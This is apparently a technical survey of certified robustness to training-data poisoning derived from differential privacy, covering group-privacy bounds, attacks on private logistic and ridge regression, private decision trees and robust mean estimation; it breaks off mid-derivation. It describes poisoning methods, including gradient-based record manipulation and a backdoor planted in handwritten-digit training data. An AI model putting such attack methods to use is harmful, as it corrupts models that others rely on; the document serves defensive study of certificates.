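# Certified robustness to training-data poisoning from differential privacy and sensitivity bounds

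## Background: what a poisoning certificate claims and how differential privacy supplies one

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters, adds or removes some of the records used to train a machine-learning model, without touching the finished model. Suppose a mail provider retrains its spam filter each week on messages that users have labelled. A spammer opens forty accounts and from each one labels as legitimate a message that mentions a certain pharmacy. If the filter learns to associate the pharmacy with legitimate mail, the pharmacy's advertisements reach inboxes the following week, while the filter's accuracy on all other mail hardly changes.

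Most of the evidence for defenses against such attacks is empirical, meaning that known attacks failed when tested against the defended learner. This evidence can become outdated as new attacks appear. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, note that several defenses for federated learning (training one shared model on data that stays with many users) later failed against stronger attacks that adapted to them.

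A certificate is a proof that altering at most k training records cannot push a stated output of the learner past a stated limit. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026), for instance, defines a predictor as robust at an input if it returns the same label for every corrupted version of the data within the attacker's reach. Unlike a test against known attacks, such a proof also covers attacks not yet invented, provided they stay within the same limit on altered records. But a certificate for 10 records gives no guarantee against an attacker who alters 11.

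Some researchers obtain such proofs by analyzing one particular learner, such as a decision tree or a nearest-neighbor classifier. Others train an ensemble on different parts of the data and count how many votes a poisoned record could change. This report covers proofs based on differential privacy, a property that cryptographers devised to protect the people whose data are in a statistical database. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect an algorithm's output, whether the record is honest or forged. In *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) count this limit as a benefit separate from privacy.

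### The attacker and the count of changed records

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, assume a strong attacker. This attacker knows the whole training set D, the learning algorithm and the distribution of the random noise that the algorithm uses, though not the particular noise values it will draw. The attacker may change features or labels, add records and delete records, up to k changes in all. The data sets within reach form a ball around the clean one:

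$$\mathcal{B}(D,k) = \{\tilde D : d(D,\tilde D) \le k\}.$$

Here k is the poisoning budget and d counts changed records. A record is usually one training example, though some certificates treat all of one user's data as a single record. The ball does not restrict the contents of a changed record.

Conventions for what counts as one change differ, even between two versions of the same paper. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced what is now called differential privacy. It treats a database as a list of fixed length and counts the positions at which two lists differ, so replacing a record is one change. The 2017 journal version counts the additions and deletions that turn one data set into the other, so replacing a record is two changes, a deletion and an addition.

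A proof for 10 additions or deletions therefore covers only 5 replacements. A proof for fixed-length lists, strictly read, covers no additions or deletions. Rose and Oprea use this setting, so their attacker can only make replacements. Anyone comparing k across papers first has to check which kinds of change each proof covers.

### Sensitivity and differential privacy

The sensitivity of a computed quantity f is the largest change in f when one record changes:

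$$\Delta f = \max_{D \sim D'} \lVert f(D) - f(D') \rVert,$$

where D ~ D′ means that the two data sets differ in one record. Take the average of n numbers that all lie between 0 and 1. Replacing one of them moves the average by at most 1/n. If the numbers had no bounds, a single forged record could drag the average anywhere and the sensitivity would be infinite, which is why private learners clip each record's contribution to a fixed size before they use it. By the triangle inequality, k changed records move f by at most kΔf.

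That last statement is already a certificate, and it needs no randomness. The trouble is that few learners have a sensitivity that anyone can compute and that comes out small. A predicted label is worse still, since it jumps: close to a decision boundary one record can tip it from one class to another. Noise smooths the jump into a gradual shift of probabilities, and differential privacy is the condition that the shift be small. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all D ~ D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

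$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε and adds at most δ. With ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.105, so a probability of 2% can rise to about 2.2%, plus δ. The 2006 paper has δ = 0 and uses the name ε-indistinguishability for the property; a separate paper from the same year added the δ term.

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, stress that the data sets in this definition are fixed and that the probabilities come only from the algorithm's randomness. Because the inequality assumes nothing about where the data came from, it holds even when an attacker writes the records.

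They also read the inequality as a limit on detection. An observer sees the output and must decide whether the data set was D or D′. If the observer tolerates a false-alarm rate of α, the chance of detecting the change is at most e^ε α + δ. At ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and a 5% false-alarm rate, that is 5.5%, compared with 5% for random guessing. This limit connects privacy to poisoning. If one forged record reliably flipped the spam filter's verdict on pharmacy advertisements, an observer could detect the record from the flipped verdict, so a bound that rules out reliable detection also rules out a reliable effect from any single record.

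Mironov (2017) points out in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that a single (ε, δ) pair does not show whether protection weakens gradually or vanishes in the fraction δ of cases where the ε bound may fail. A cautious reader of a poisoning certificate should assume the worse case, in which a forged record can have any effect with probability δ. The standard advice is to keep δ far below 1/N, where N is the number of contributors.

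For a numerical quantity the usual way to meet the definition is the Gaussian mechanism, which releases f(D) plus normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. For ε below 1 it suffices that

$$\sigma > \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\;\Delta_2 f}{\varepsilon},$$

where Δ₂f is the sensitivity in ordinary Euclidean distance. So the noise grows with the influence of one record and with the strictness of the guarantee. Take the average of 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, under replacement, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. One record moves the average by at most 0.0001, and the formula asks for σ of about 0.0053, some fifty times as much.

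Training a model takes many noisy steps rather than one, and every step uses the data again. Adding up the (ε, δ) pairs of the steps gives a valid total but a wasteful one. Rényi differential privacy, Mironov's proposal, adds up better. It measures the distance between two output distributions P and Q by the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

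and requires that this divergence between M(D) and M(D′) be at most some ρ whenever D ~ D′. The divergence averages a power of the probability ratio instead of looking only at its worst value. A larger α puts more weight on outcomes where the ratio is extreme, and in the limit α = ∞ only the worst ratio counts, which brings back differential privacy with δ = 0.

At a fixed α, the ρ values of successive steps add, even when a later step depends on the result of an earlier one. The Gaussian mechanism has ρ = α(Δ₂f)²/(2σ²), and a total of ρ implies (ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ)-differential privacy.

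For 100 Gaussian releases, each with noise 50 times the sensitivity, and a total δ of 10⁻⁶, summing the pairs gives an ε of about 12.2. With the same noise, summing the ρ and converting at the best α, about 27, gives 1.07. Many results on DP-SGD, the standard method for training neural networks privately with clipped and noisy gradients, also use this second method of accounting. The draft *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) sets out the definition, the composition theorem and the Gaussian mechanism for a proof assistant, which is a start on machine-checking the theory.

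One more property turns a statement about a trained model into a statement about what the model does. If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private and g is any function that does not look at the training data again, then g(M(D)) is (ε, δ)-differentially private too. For a deterministic g the proof is one line. The event that g(M(D)) falls in S is the event that M(D) falls in the set g⁻¹(S), and the definition already covers that set:

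$$\Pr[g(M(D)) \in S] = \Pr[M(D) \in g^{-1}(S)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D') \in g^{-1}(S)] + \delta.$$

This is the post-processing property. The function g can be the model's label for a particular message, its loss on a test set, or the damage an attacker hopes to cause, and the same privacy proof covers all of them. The condition on g is easy to break in practice. If an engineer tunes the spam filter's threshold on the same training messages without adding noise, the proof no longer applies to the result because the tuning uses the data a second time.

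### From one changed record to k

The definition speaks of one record and the attacker has k. To close the gap, walk from the clean data set to the poisoned one a record at a time: D₀ is clean, D₁ has one change, and so on up to D_k, the set that the attacker submits. Fix an outcome S and write pᵢ for the probability of S when the learner trains on Dᵢ. Each step permits one application of the definition:

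$$p_k \le e^{\varepsilon}p_{k-1} + \delta \le e^{2\varepsilon}p_{k-2} + \delta(1 + e^{\varepsilon}) \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon}p_0 + \delta\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right).$$

Summing the geometric series gives

$$p_k \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,p_0 + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

For data sets that differ in k records, group privacy replaces ε with kε and δ with δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). Dwork and colleagues prove the case δ = 0 using a chain of databases in which each neighbors the next, and Xie and colleagues state the general result. The intermediate data sets need not be ones that an attacker would submit, because the definition of differential privacy covers all neighboring pairs. The argument also works from the poisoned data set to the clean one, so it bounds how far a probability can fall as well as how far it can rise. Here k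 is the number of records that differ, which exceeds the number the attacker changed directly if changing one record also changes others that depend on it.

The table below gives the bound for ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The last column gives the upper bound on the probability, after poisoning, of an outcome that has probability 1% on clean data.

| Changed records k | Factor e^(kε) | Multiplier on δ | Ceiling on a 1% outcome |
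|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 16 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 61 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 148 | 1,402 | none |

Suppose the mail provider trains with this guarantee, and a filter trained on clean data would let the pharmacy's advertisement through in 1% of training runs. Ten forged labels can raise that to at most 2.7%, and the spammer's forty accounts can raise it to at most 55%. From 47 records on, the bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. This exponential growth in kε is the central difficulty of the approach. Even an ε that privacy researchers would regard as strict gives a certificate for only a few dozen records, however large the training set.

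Some of this weakness comes from the argument, though, not the learner. In the earlier example of a noisy average of 10,000 numbers, replacing fifty records can shift the average by at most 0.005, a little less than one standard deviation of the noise. Comparing the two bell curves directly shows that the probability of an outcome can rise from 5% on clean data to about 24%. The group privacy bound, with its factor of 148, allows the same probability to reach 100%.

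So a certificate that stops holding at k = 50 is not evidence that an attack with 50 records exists. Some of the later work on private learners that Rose and Oprea describe tightens this count by using fuller descriptions of the noise than a single (ε, δ) pair.

### An average cost or a most likely prediction

Post-processing leaves open which output to protect, and certificates from differential privacy mostly protect one of two.

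Ma and colleagues bound an expected cost. The cost C is low when the attack succeeds. It could be the squared distance between the learned parameters and the ones the attacker wants, or the model's loss on a set of messages that carry the attacker's labels. The attacker tries to minimize the average J(D̃) = E[C(M(D̃))]. If C is never negative and δ = 0, group privacy limits how far the attacker can lower each probability Pr[C > a], and therefore how far the average can fall: J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) J(D), where k is the number of changed records. At ε = 0.1, changing ten records cannot reduce the expected cost below 37% of its clean value. With fifty, the bound drops to 0.7%, which is too weak to be useful.

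Xie and colleagues also use such a bound, which they call "certified attack inefficacy", and they add a guarantee for single predictions. For an input x, they average the model's confidence in each class over the randomness of training and define the prediction as the class with the highest average. A certificate for x proves that poisoning does not change this prediction. When δ = 0, changing k records can lower the top class's average F_A by at most a factor of e^(kε) and raise the runner-up's average F_B by at most the same factor, so the prediction stays the same as long as F_A > e^(2kε) F_B. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the condition holds up to k = 10, so the certified radius at x is 10.

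The provider can compute this radius from the data it received, whether or not they are poisoned. Because distance is symmetric, if the received data are within 10 changes of the clean data, the clean data would have led to the same prediction.

Neither guarantee implies the other. Poisoning can flip the classification of one pharmacy advertisement, as the spammer intended, while the average loss over a large test set stays about the same. Certifying the classification of that advertisement does not limit how poisoning affects other mail.

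Both guarantees concern the distribution over training runs, but a company that trains once deploys a single draw from that distribution. For the input with averages 0.8 and 0.1, if each trained model puts all its confidence in one class, 20% of runs on clean data already return something other than the top class. By group privacy, that share may be as high as 54% after ten changes. The certificate still holds, because no single rival class can overtake the top one. The company therefore has only an upper bound on the chance that its one model returns another class, and in this example the bound is above one half.

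To give customers the certified prediction, it would have to retrain many times on the same data with fresh noise, average the confidences and allow for sampling error in the average. The attacker must also not know the noise until the data are fixed. If the attacker knows it before then, the learner is a deterministic function of its training set, and differential privacy does not limit how much one record can change the result.

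## Private logistic and ridge regression: the first certificate and attacks on it

Ma and colleagues proved in 2019 that the bound on an expected cost holds for every differentially private learner. They then attacked two simple private learners, logistic regression and ridge regression, to see how close a real attack could come to the bound. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of a record's features into the probability of a class. Ridge regression predicts a number from such a sum and penalizes large weights during training. In both, each training set has a single best set of weights, so the effect of one altered record is much easier to calculate than in a deep network.

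### The floor under the attacker's cost

The proof starts from the fact that the average of a cost C that is never negative equals the area under its tail probabilities. For data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and a learner with δ = 0, this gives

$$J(D)=\int_0^\infty \Pr[C(M(D))>a]\,da \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\int_0^\infty \Pr[C(M(D'))>a]\,da = e^{\varepsilon}J(D').$$

The inequality follows from applying differential privacy to the event C > a for every level a. Dividing by e^ε gives J(D′) ≥ e^(−ε) J(D), and repeating the step k times gives the lower bound e^(−kε) J(D).

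When an attacker wants to raise a loss rather than lower a cost, Ma and colleagues set C to minus the loss. By the same argument, k changes can multiply the expected loss by at most e^(kε).

An attacker who wants to cut the expected cost by a factor τ must therefore change at least ln(τ)/ε records. At ε = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least 7 records and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 24. If the attacker changes 100 records, the lower bound on the expected cost is e^(−10), or 0.0045%, of the clean cost, which is practically no protection.

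When δ is above zero, the theorem needs a cost with a ceiling C̄. The proof now picks up an extra δ at every level a. Integrated up to infinity, that term is infinite, while a ceiling holds it to C̄δ. This is a real weakness and not just an awkward step in the proof. Suppose that clean training produces a model of cost one billion with probability 10⁻⁶ and a model of cost zero otherwise, so that the expected cost is 1,000. A learner with δ = 10⁻⁶ may lose that rare outcome altogether when one record changes, and the expected cost then drops from 1,000 to zero. With the ceiling in place, the floor after k changes is

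$$J(\tilde D)\ge \max\left\{e^{-k\varepsilon}\left(J(D)+\frac{\bar C\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right)-\frac{\bar C\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1},\;0\right\}.$$

If δ = 0, no finite number of changed records can reduce a positive expected cost to zero, but if δ > 0, the guaranteed lower bound on that cost eventually reaches zero. For ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and a clean cost of half the maximum, this happens at 109 changed records.

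### Two ways to make a regression private

Both of the regressions that Ma and colleagues attacked choose the weights θ that minimize a sum of losses plus a penalty:

$$F_D(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta,z_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

There are two standard ways to add the noise, and *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) works out both for classifiers of this kind. Output perturbation trains the ordinary model and then adds a random vector b to its weights. Objective perturbation, which was new in that paper, adds the term bᵀθ to the training objective before minimizing it.

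The amount of noise for output perturbation depends on how far one record can move the minimizer. Suppose that no single record's loss has a gradient longer than L (its Lipschitz constant), and replace record z with z′. Let θ₁ be the minimizer before the replacement and θ₂ the minimizer after it. At θ₁ the gradient of the old objective is zero. The gradient of the new objective at the same point is therefore ∇ℓ(θ₁, z′) − ∇ℓ(θ₁, z), whose length is at most 2L. The penalty makes the objective curve upward in every direction, so at a distance r from the new minimizer the gradient has length at least λr. Putting the two facts together,

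$$\lambda\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert\le 2L,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert\le\frac{2L}{\lambda}.$$

Ma and colleagues used λ = 10 throughout and scaled every record's features to length at most 1. For logistic regression this makes L = 1, and one record moves the weights by at most 0.2. The squared error of ridge regression has a gradient that grows with the weights, so there is no L until something limits them. Ma and colleagues kept the weights within a ball of radius 2 and the labels between −1 and 1. The prediction error is then at most 3, L is 3, and one record moves the weights by at most 0.6. (The derivation still works when a minimizer lies on the edge of the ball.)

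Chaudhuri and colleagues average the losses instead of summing them and weight the penalty by Λ, which is equivalent to setting λ = nΛ. The sensitivity shrinks as the data set grows if Λ is fixed, but not if λ is fixed at 10, as in the attack experiments.

To get δ = 0, output perturbation can draw the noise b with density proportional to exp(−ε‖b‖/Δ), where Δ is the sensitivity. In d dimensions, the average length of this noise is dΔ/ε. For logistic regression with two features, λ = 10 and ε = 0.1, the average is 4. Ordinary logistic regression learns weights of length 2.6 on the two-feature data set described below, so the noise would on average be longer than the weights.

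Objective perturbation needs a different argument. For a given training set, only one value of b leads to any particular θ, namely

$$b=-\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla\ell(\theta,z_i)-\lambda\theta.$$

Adding or removing a record changes that b by at most L. *Private Convex Empirical Risk Minimization and High-dimensional Regression* (Kifer, Smith and Thakurta, 2012) draws b with density proportional to exp(−ε‖b‖/(2L)), so the change alters the noise density by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The map from b to θ also scales volume by a slightly different factor on the two data sets, which contributes another factor of at most e^(ε/2) if λ is at least 2c/ε, where c is the largest curvature of one record's loss. For logistic regression c is 1/4, so ε = 0.1 requires λ of at least 5. The paper also extends the method to weights confined to a bounded set, which is needed for ridge regression.

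Kifer and colleagues count adding or removing one record as one change, so overwriting a record counts as two. If a learner's ε comes from their theorem as stated, an attacker who overwrites k records can reduce the cost to no less than e^(−2kε) times its original value. At ε = 0.1, the minimum number of overwritten records needed to halve the cost therefore falls from 7 to 4.

### An attack through the optimality conditions

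The attacker in Ma and colleagues' experiments changes existing records but doesn't add or delete any. It changes only features when attacking logistic regression, but both features and labels when attacking ridge regression. The attack first chooses k records, then adjusts them by stochastic gradient descent to minimize the attacker's objective.

Each step draws a noise vector b, trains the private model with it, and asks how the cost would change if one poisoned record zᵢ moved slightly. The difficulty is that the record affects the cost only through training. The attacker gets around this with the optimality condition of objective perturbation, which the trained weights must satisfy:

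$$f(\theta,z_i)=\sum_j\nabla\ell(\theta,z_j)+\lambda\theta+b=0.$$

If zᵢ moves, θ has to move as well to keep f at zero. Differentiating the condition gives

$$\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial z_i}=-\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i},$$

and the chain rule turns this into a gradient of the cost. The matrix that the attacker inverts has eigenvalues of at least λ, so a stronger penalty weakens each poisoned record here just as it does in the sensitivity bound. After every step the attack pulls features back to length at most 1 and labels back to between −1 and 1, since values outside those limits would be easy to spot.

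Ma and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the k records. Shallow selection takes the records whose gradients are largest at the start. Deep selection first solves an easier problem in which every record may move, with a small penalty for moving, and then keeps the k that moved furthest. They also tried an attack that takes less computation and ignores the noise, setting b to zero during optimization. Deep selection with the noise included was generally the most effective combination.

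### What the attacks achieved

The most detailed results come from Ma and colleagues' attacks on objective-perturbed logistic regression with ε = 0.1, using a synthetic set of 317 points with two features. Here are the expected costs the strongest attack reached when it poisoned ten records and when it poisoned all 317.

| Attacker's goal | Cost, 10 records | Cost, all 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss on an evaluation set (cost is minus the loss) | −0.60 | −1.79 |
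| Lower the loss on labels the attacker chose | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Move the weights toward (2.6, 0) | 3.43 | 1.20 |

Poisoning ten records did not reduce the cost significantly, but between 20 and 100 records the cost fell as k grew for all three goals. When the attacker controlled every point and aimed for the weights (2.6, 0), ordinary logistic regression learned (2.21, 0.04) from the poisoned set and (1.86, 1.85) from the clean one.

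Two experiments used real data. The first used a dataset of 310 orthopedic patients, each described by six measurements, to predict whether a patient's vertebrae are abnormal. The attacker picked ten similar abnormal patients and tried to make the model classify them as normal, using between 20 and 100 poisoned records against logistic regression with ε = 0.1. A model that assigns equal probability to normal and abnormal for these patients has a logistic loss of ln 2, about 0.69, on the attacker's target label. The attack brought the expected loss below ln 2 under both output and objective perturbation, so on average the models favored the wrong diagnosis. This result is an average over ten patients and many training runs, and a guarantee for any one patient would need a pointwise certificate.

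The second dataset has 1,598 red wines, each with eleven features and a quality score. The attack targeted ridge regression with ε = 1 and aimed to get a high predicted score for a wine of the lowest quality. Poisoning 100 wines, 6.3% of the set, reduced the cost effectively under both kinds of noise. The certificate was too weak to rule this out. At ε = 1 it allows a single poisoned record to halve the cost, and 100 records to reduce it to e^(−100) of its original value.

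### Why the attacks stop short of the bound

In all of these experiments the attacks stayed well above the floor. With all 317 points under the attacker's control, the floor is e^(−31.7), about 10⁻¹⁴ of the clean cost, while the attack on the weights got no lower than 1.20. Ma and colleagues give two possible reasons but leave the question open. The bound uses only differential privacy, so a proof specific to the learner might give a higher floor. Alternatively, the attack may be too weak, because choosing the best k records is a combinatorial problem and both selection rules are heuristics.

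For output perturbation, part of the answer takes one line. The noise has mean zero and does not depend on the data, so when the cost is half the squared distance to a target θ′,

$$J(\tilde D)=\tfrac12\lVert\hat\theta(\tilde D)-\theta'\rVert^2+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert b\rVert^2,$$

where θ̂(D̃) is the model before the noise. The attacker can influence only the first term. With two features, λ = 10 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 12, however many records the attacker controls. So for this learner and this cost the general bound is far too pessimistic, and no better attack could close the gap. It isn't much of a defense, though. The floor is high because the noise spoils the weights for everybody, including people who use the model honestly.

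Ma and colleagues also fixed k at 100 on the synthetic set and raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5, and the attack's cost moved closer to the lower bound. For a non-negative cost, that bound is already almost zero at ε = 0.1, so the narrower gap means the attack does better with less noise. It gives no reason to think the bound is tight.

### Accuracy guarantees for private decision trees

The theorem applies to any private learner, and because accuracy is non-negative, it also limits how much an attacker can lower accuracy. Vos, Vos and colleagues (2023) apply it this way in *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning*. If the expected accuracy on clean data is A, then after k changes to the data it is at least e^(−kε)A.

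Their learner, PrivaTree, builds a decision tree, a short sequence of questions about a record's features that ends in a predicted class. It sorts each numerical feature into ten bins and picks each question at random, favoring better ones. It then labels each end point by a noisy majority vote. A record passes through one question per level and reaches one end point, so the total ε is the sum of the ε used at those steps.

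Vos and colleagues compared trees of depth 4 with output-perturbed logistic regression on 16 numerical data sets. The table shows results for two of these sets, with 13,376 and 566,602 records.

| Data set | Learner | ε | Clean accuracy | Guarantee at 0.1% poisoned | Guarantee at 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicTelescope | PrivaTree | 0.01 | 58.5% | 52.9% | 20.1% |
| MagicTelescope | Logistic regression | 0.01 | 56.6% | 51.2% | 19.4% |
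| MagicTelescope | PrivaTree | 0.1 | 65.4% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| MagicTelescope | Logistic regression | 0.1 | 60.1% | 22.1% | 0.0% |
| covertype | PrivaTree | 0.01 | 72.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| covertype | Logistic regression | 0.01 | 58.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

At ε = 0.01 and 0.1% poisoning, the trees have the higher guarantee on eleven data sets, logistic regression has it on four, and both guarantees are zero on one. Each guarantee is the learner's clean accuracy multiplied by the same factor, e^(−kε), so a tree gets a better certificate only because its clean accuracy is higher.

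The guarantees also cover few records in absolute terms. In five-fold cross-validation, each model trains on four fifths of the data, so 0.1% is 10 records of MagicTelescope and 453 of covertype. The bound depends on the number of records rather than their share, so the larger data set has almost no guarantee left at 0.1%.

All 16 data sets have two classes of equal size, so a rule that ignores the training data and always gives the same answer is right half the time and can't be poisoned. Most of the guarantees are no better than that. Only three of the trees and one of the logistic regressions have a guarantee above 50% at 0.1% poisoning, all at ε = 0.01, and none does at 0.5%.

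Some of this comes from the choice of cost function. Applying Ma and colleagues' other inequality to the error rate shows that k changes can multiply the expected error by at most e^(kε). This gives a higher lower bound on accuracy when accuracy is above one half and k is small. For the MagicTelescope tree at ε = 0.01, the guaranteed accuracy after ten changes rises from 52.9% to 54.1%. For the covertype tree, the guarantee stays above chance for up to 60 changed records instead of 37, out of about 450,000.

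As with the regressions, the trees withstood an actual attack much better than their certificates guarantee. Vos and colleagues planted a backdoor in a training set of 11,200 images of handwritten zeros and ones by adding copies of zeros with a small pattern in the corner and the label "one". With 0.01% of the training set poisoned, about one image, an ordinary tree classified almost every zero with the pattern as a one. The private trees made this mistake less than 20% of the time on average, even with 1% of the set poisoned, or 112 images. At that level, the certificate for ε = 0.01 allows an attack success rate of at least 67%, and the one for ε = 0.1 allows nearly 100%. Accuracy on clean test images was 99.6% for the ordinary tree, 95.1% for the private tree with ε = 0.1, and only 77.7% for the one with ε = 0.01.

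## Estimating a mean from corrupted data: when privacy implies robustness and the reverse

The guarantees for private regressions and trees covered only a few dozen records, and a larger training set did not increase that number. Estimating a mean is simpler, and the number of records a privacy proof covers can grow with the data set. The proof still multiplies a probability by e^(kε), but for a mean that probability can be extremely small to begin with.

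Let M be an ε-private estimator of a mean μ, with δ = 0. It fails if its answer misses μ by more than a tolerance α, and on clean data it fails with probability at most β. Failure is an event like any other, so group privacy gives, for a data set D̃ with k corrupted records,

$$\Pr[\lVert M(\tilde D)-\mu\rVert>\alpha]\;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\lVert M(D)-\mu\rVert>\alpha]\;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\beta.$$

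The failure probability stays at or below q as long as k is at most ln(q/β)/ε. With β = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.1, that is 92 records for q = 1% and 131 for q = 1/2. From 139 records on, the bound exceeds 1. So the estimator tolerates roughly ln(1/β)/ε corruptions with the same tolerance α.

Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou call this result folklore in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023). In *Privacy Induces Robustness* (2022), Georgiev and Hopkins extend it to δ above zero, where the bound becomes e^(kε)(β + kδ). If δ is also 10⁻⁶, even the slightly tighter group privacy formula allows only 107 corruptions before the failure probability can reach one half.

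For the average of n numbers between 0 and 1, k can grow with n. Suppose the estimator adds Laplace noise with density proportional to exp(−nε|x|), and the target is the average of the clean records. The noise exceeds α in magnitude with probability β = e^(−αnε), so ln(1/β)/ε equals αn. For 10,000 records and α = 0.0138, β is about 10⁻⁶ and the estimator tolerates about 138 corruptions. For a million records and the same α, it tolerates about 13,800.

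This agrees with a direct calculation, since turning αn zeros into ones moves the average by exactly α. With 10,000 records, the true failure probability passes one half at the 139th changed record, and the theorem rules this out up to the 131st. The general bound is nearly exact here, though it was far too pessimistic for the regressions.

In robust statistics, an estimator usually has to tolerate corruption of a fixed share η of the data, say 1%, rather than a fixed number of records. Georgiev and Hopkins point out that this requires β to shrink exponentially with n. To tolerate 1,000 corrupted records out of 100,000 at ε = 0.1, β has to be about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

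Running a private estimator several times and combining the answers does not help here, although it gives most randomized algorithms a tiny failure probability β with little extra computation. Under basic composition, r runs on the same data multiply ε by r, while ln(1/β) grows by a factor of r at best, so the ratio ln(1/β)/ε does not improve. A designer has to build the small β into the estimator itself. Georgiev and Hopkins observe that private estimators with the best possible accuracy often have a small β already, though many of the fast ones do not.

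### What this implies for fast algorithms

The theorem also works in reverse, as a source of impossibility results. If no fast algorithm can tolerate a share η of corrupted records on some task, then no fast ε-private algorithm can have a failure probability as low as about e^(−ηεn) on that task. ("Fast" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.)

Georgiev and Hopkins apply this mainly to sparse mean estimation, where at most s of the unknown mean's d coordinates are nonzero. Without privacy or corruption, a fast algorithm needs on the order of s log d records. A slow algorithm can be private and robust with about as many. But fast robust algorithms need on the order of s² records, assuming a variant of the planted clique conjecture (that finding a hidden, fully connected group in a large random graph is hard). The same requirement then applies to fast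 private algorithms with a small enough β. For s = 100 and d = 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors, s log d is about 1,400 records and s² is 10,000.

Two fast algorithms from the same paper show how the theorem's guarantee depends on β. Up to logarithmic factors, the first needs (s² + ln(1/β))/(α²ε) records and the second needs s² ln(1/β)/(α²ε). The share of corrupted records that the theorem covers is ln(1/β)/ε divided by the number of records needed. As β shrinks, this share approaches α² for the first algorithm but stays at α²/s² for the second, which is 10,000 times smaller than α² when s = 100. The first algorithm has to solve large optimization problems and requires s to be at least d^0.4, while the second runs in linear time.

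Another example is learning a parity function, which labels a string of d bits by whether the number of ones in some hidden set of positions is even or odd. Gaussian elimination finds the function quickly when the labels are correct, but if a small share of them are wrong, finding even a good approximation is NP-hard. A fast private learner that needed only about ln(1/β)/(εα) examples for every β, where α is now the permitted error rate, would tolerate a share of wrong labels proportional to α and so solve the NP-hard problem. Georgiev and Hopkins conclude that no such learner exists unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

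Some of the limits hold regardless of how long the algorithm runs. Testing whether a d-dimensional Gaussian has identity covariance takes on the order of d records without privacy, but on the order of d² for a private test with a sufficiently small β. None of these results applies to a private algorithm that fails, say, 1% of the time.

### From a robust estimator to a private one

The median is robust because one corrupted record can move it only to a neighboring value. This seems close to what privacy requires, and *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (Dwork and Lei, 2009) proposed robust estimators as a starting point for private ones.

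Robustness does not by itself imply privacy, because robustness theorems assume well-behaved data, whereas privacy must hold for every data set. For example, the median of 501 zeros and 500 ones is 0, but changing a single zero to a one makes it 1. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) adds that privacy requires insensitivity to ordinary records as well as to outliers. A median released without noise is never private, however little one record changes it, because an observer can see the change.

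Dwork and Lei's solution, Propose-Test-Release, tests the data before releasing an estimate. For the median, the algorithm first obtains a private estimate of the spread of the data and divides the line into bins of width equal to the spread times n^(−1/3). It then counts how many records would have to change to push the median out of its bin. Changing one record changes this count by at most 1, so a little Laplace noise makes the count private. If the noisy count is at least about ln² n, or 85 for 10,000 records, the algorithm releases the median with noise scaled to the bin width. Otherwise it shifts the bins by half their width and repeats the test, since the median of good data may happen to lie near the edge of a bin. If the second test also fails, it returns no answer.

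Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, and Asi and colleagues independently found a more general conversion that uses the count itself to choose the answer. Each candidate answer t gets a score: the smallest number of records that must change before the robust estimator would return t, or something very close to it. The private algorithm then draws t at random with density proportional to

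$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{score}_D(t)\right).$$

For the median, the score of t is roughly the number of records between t and the true median. With ε = 0.1, the density at a candidate 30 records away is e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22 times the density at the true median.

The mechanism is private because changing one record changes every score by at most 1, which changes the expression above by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The normalizing constant changes by at most the same factor, so the density of any answer changes by a factor of at most e^ε. This holds for all data sets, well-behaved or not.

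Accuracy is where robustness comes in. A candidate with a score of at most K is (nearly) what the robust estimator would return after K corruptions. If the estimator tolerates K corruptions, that candidate is close to the truth. Candidates with higher scores are unlikely one by one, but there may be a great many of them. If the answer has d coordinates and lies within a ball of radius R, and answers within α₀ of each other count as the same, their total probability is at most

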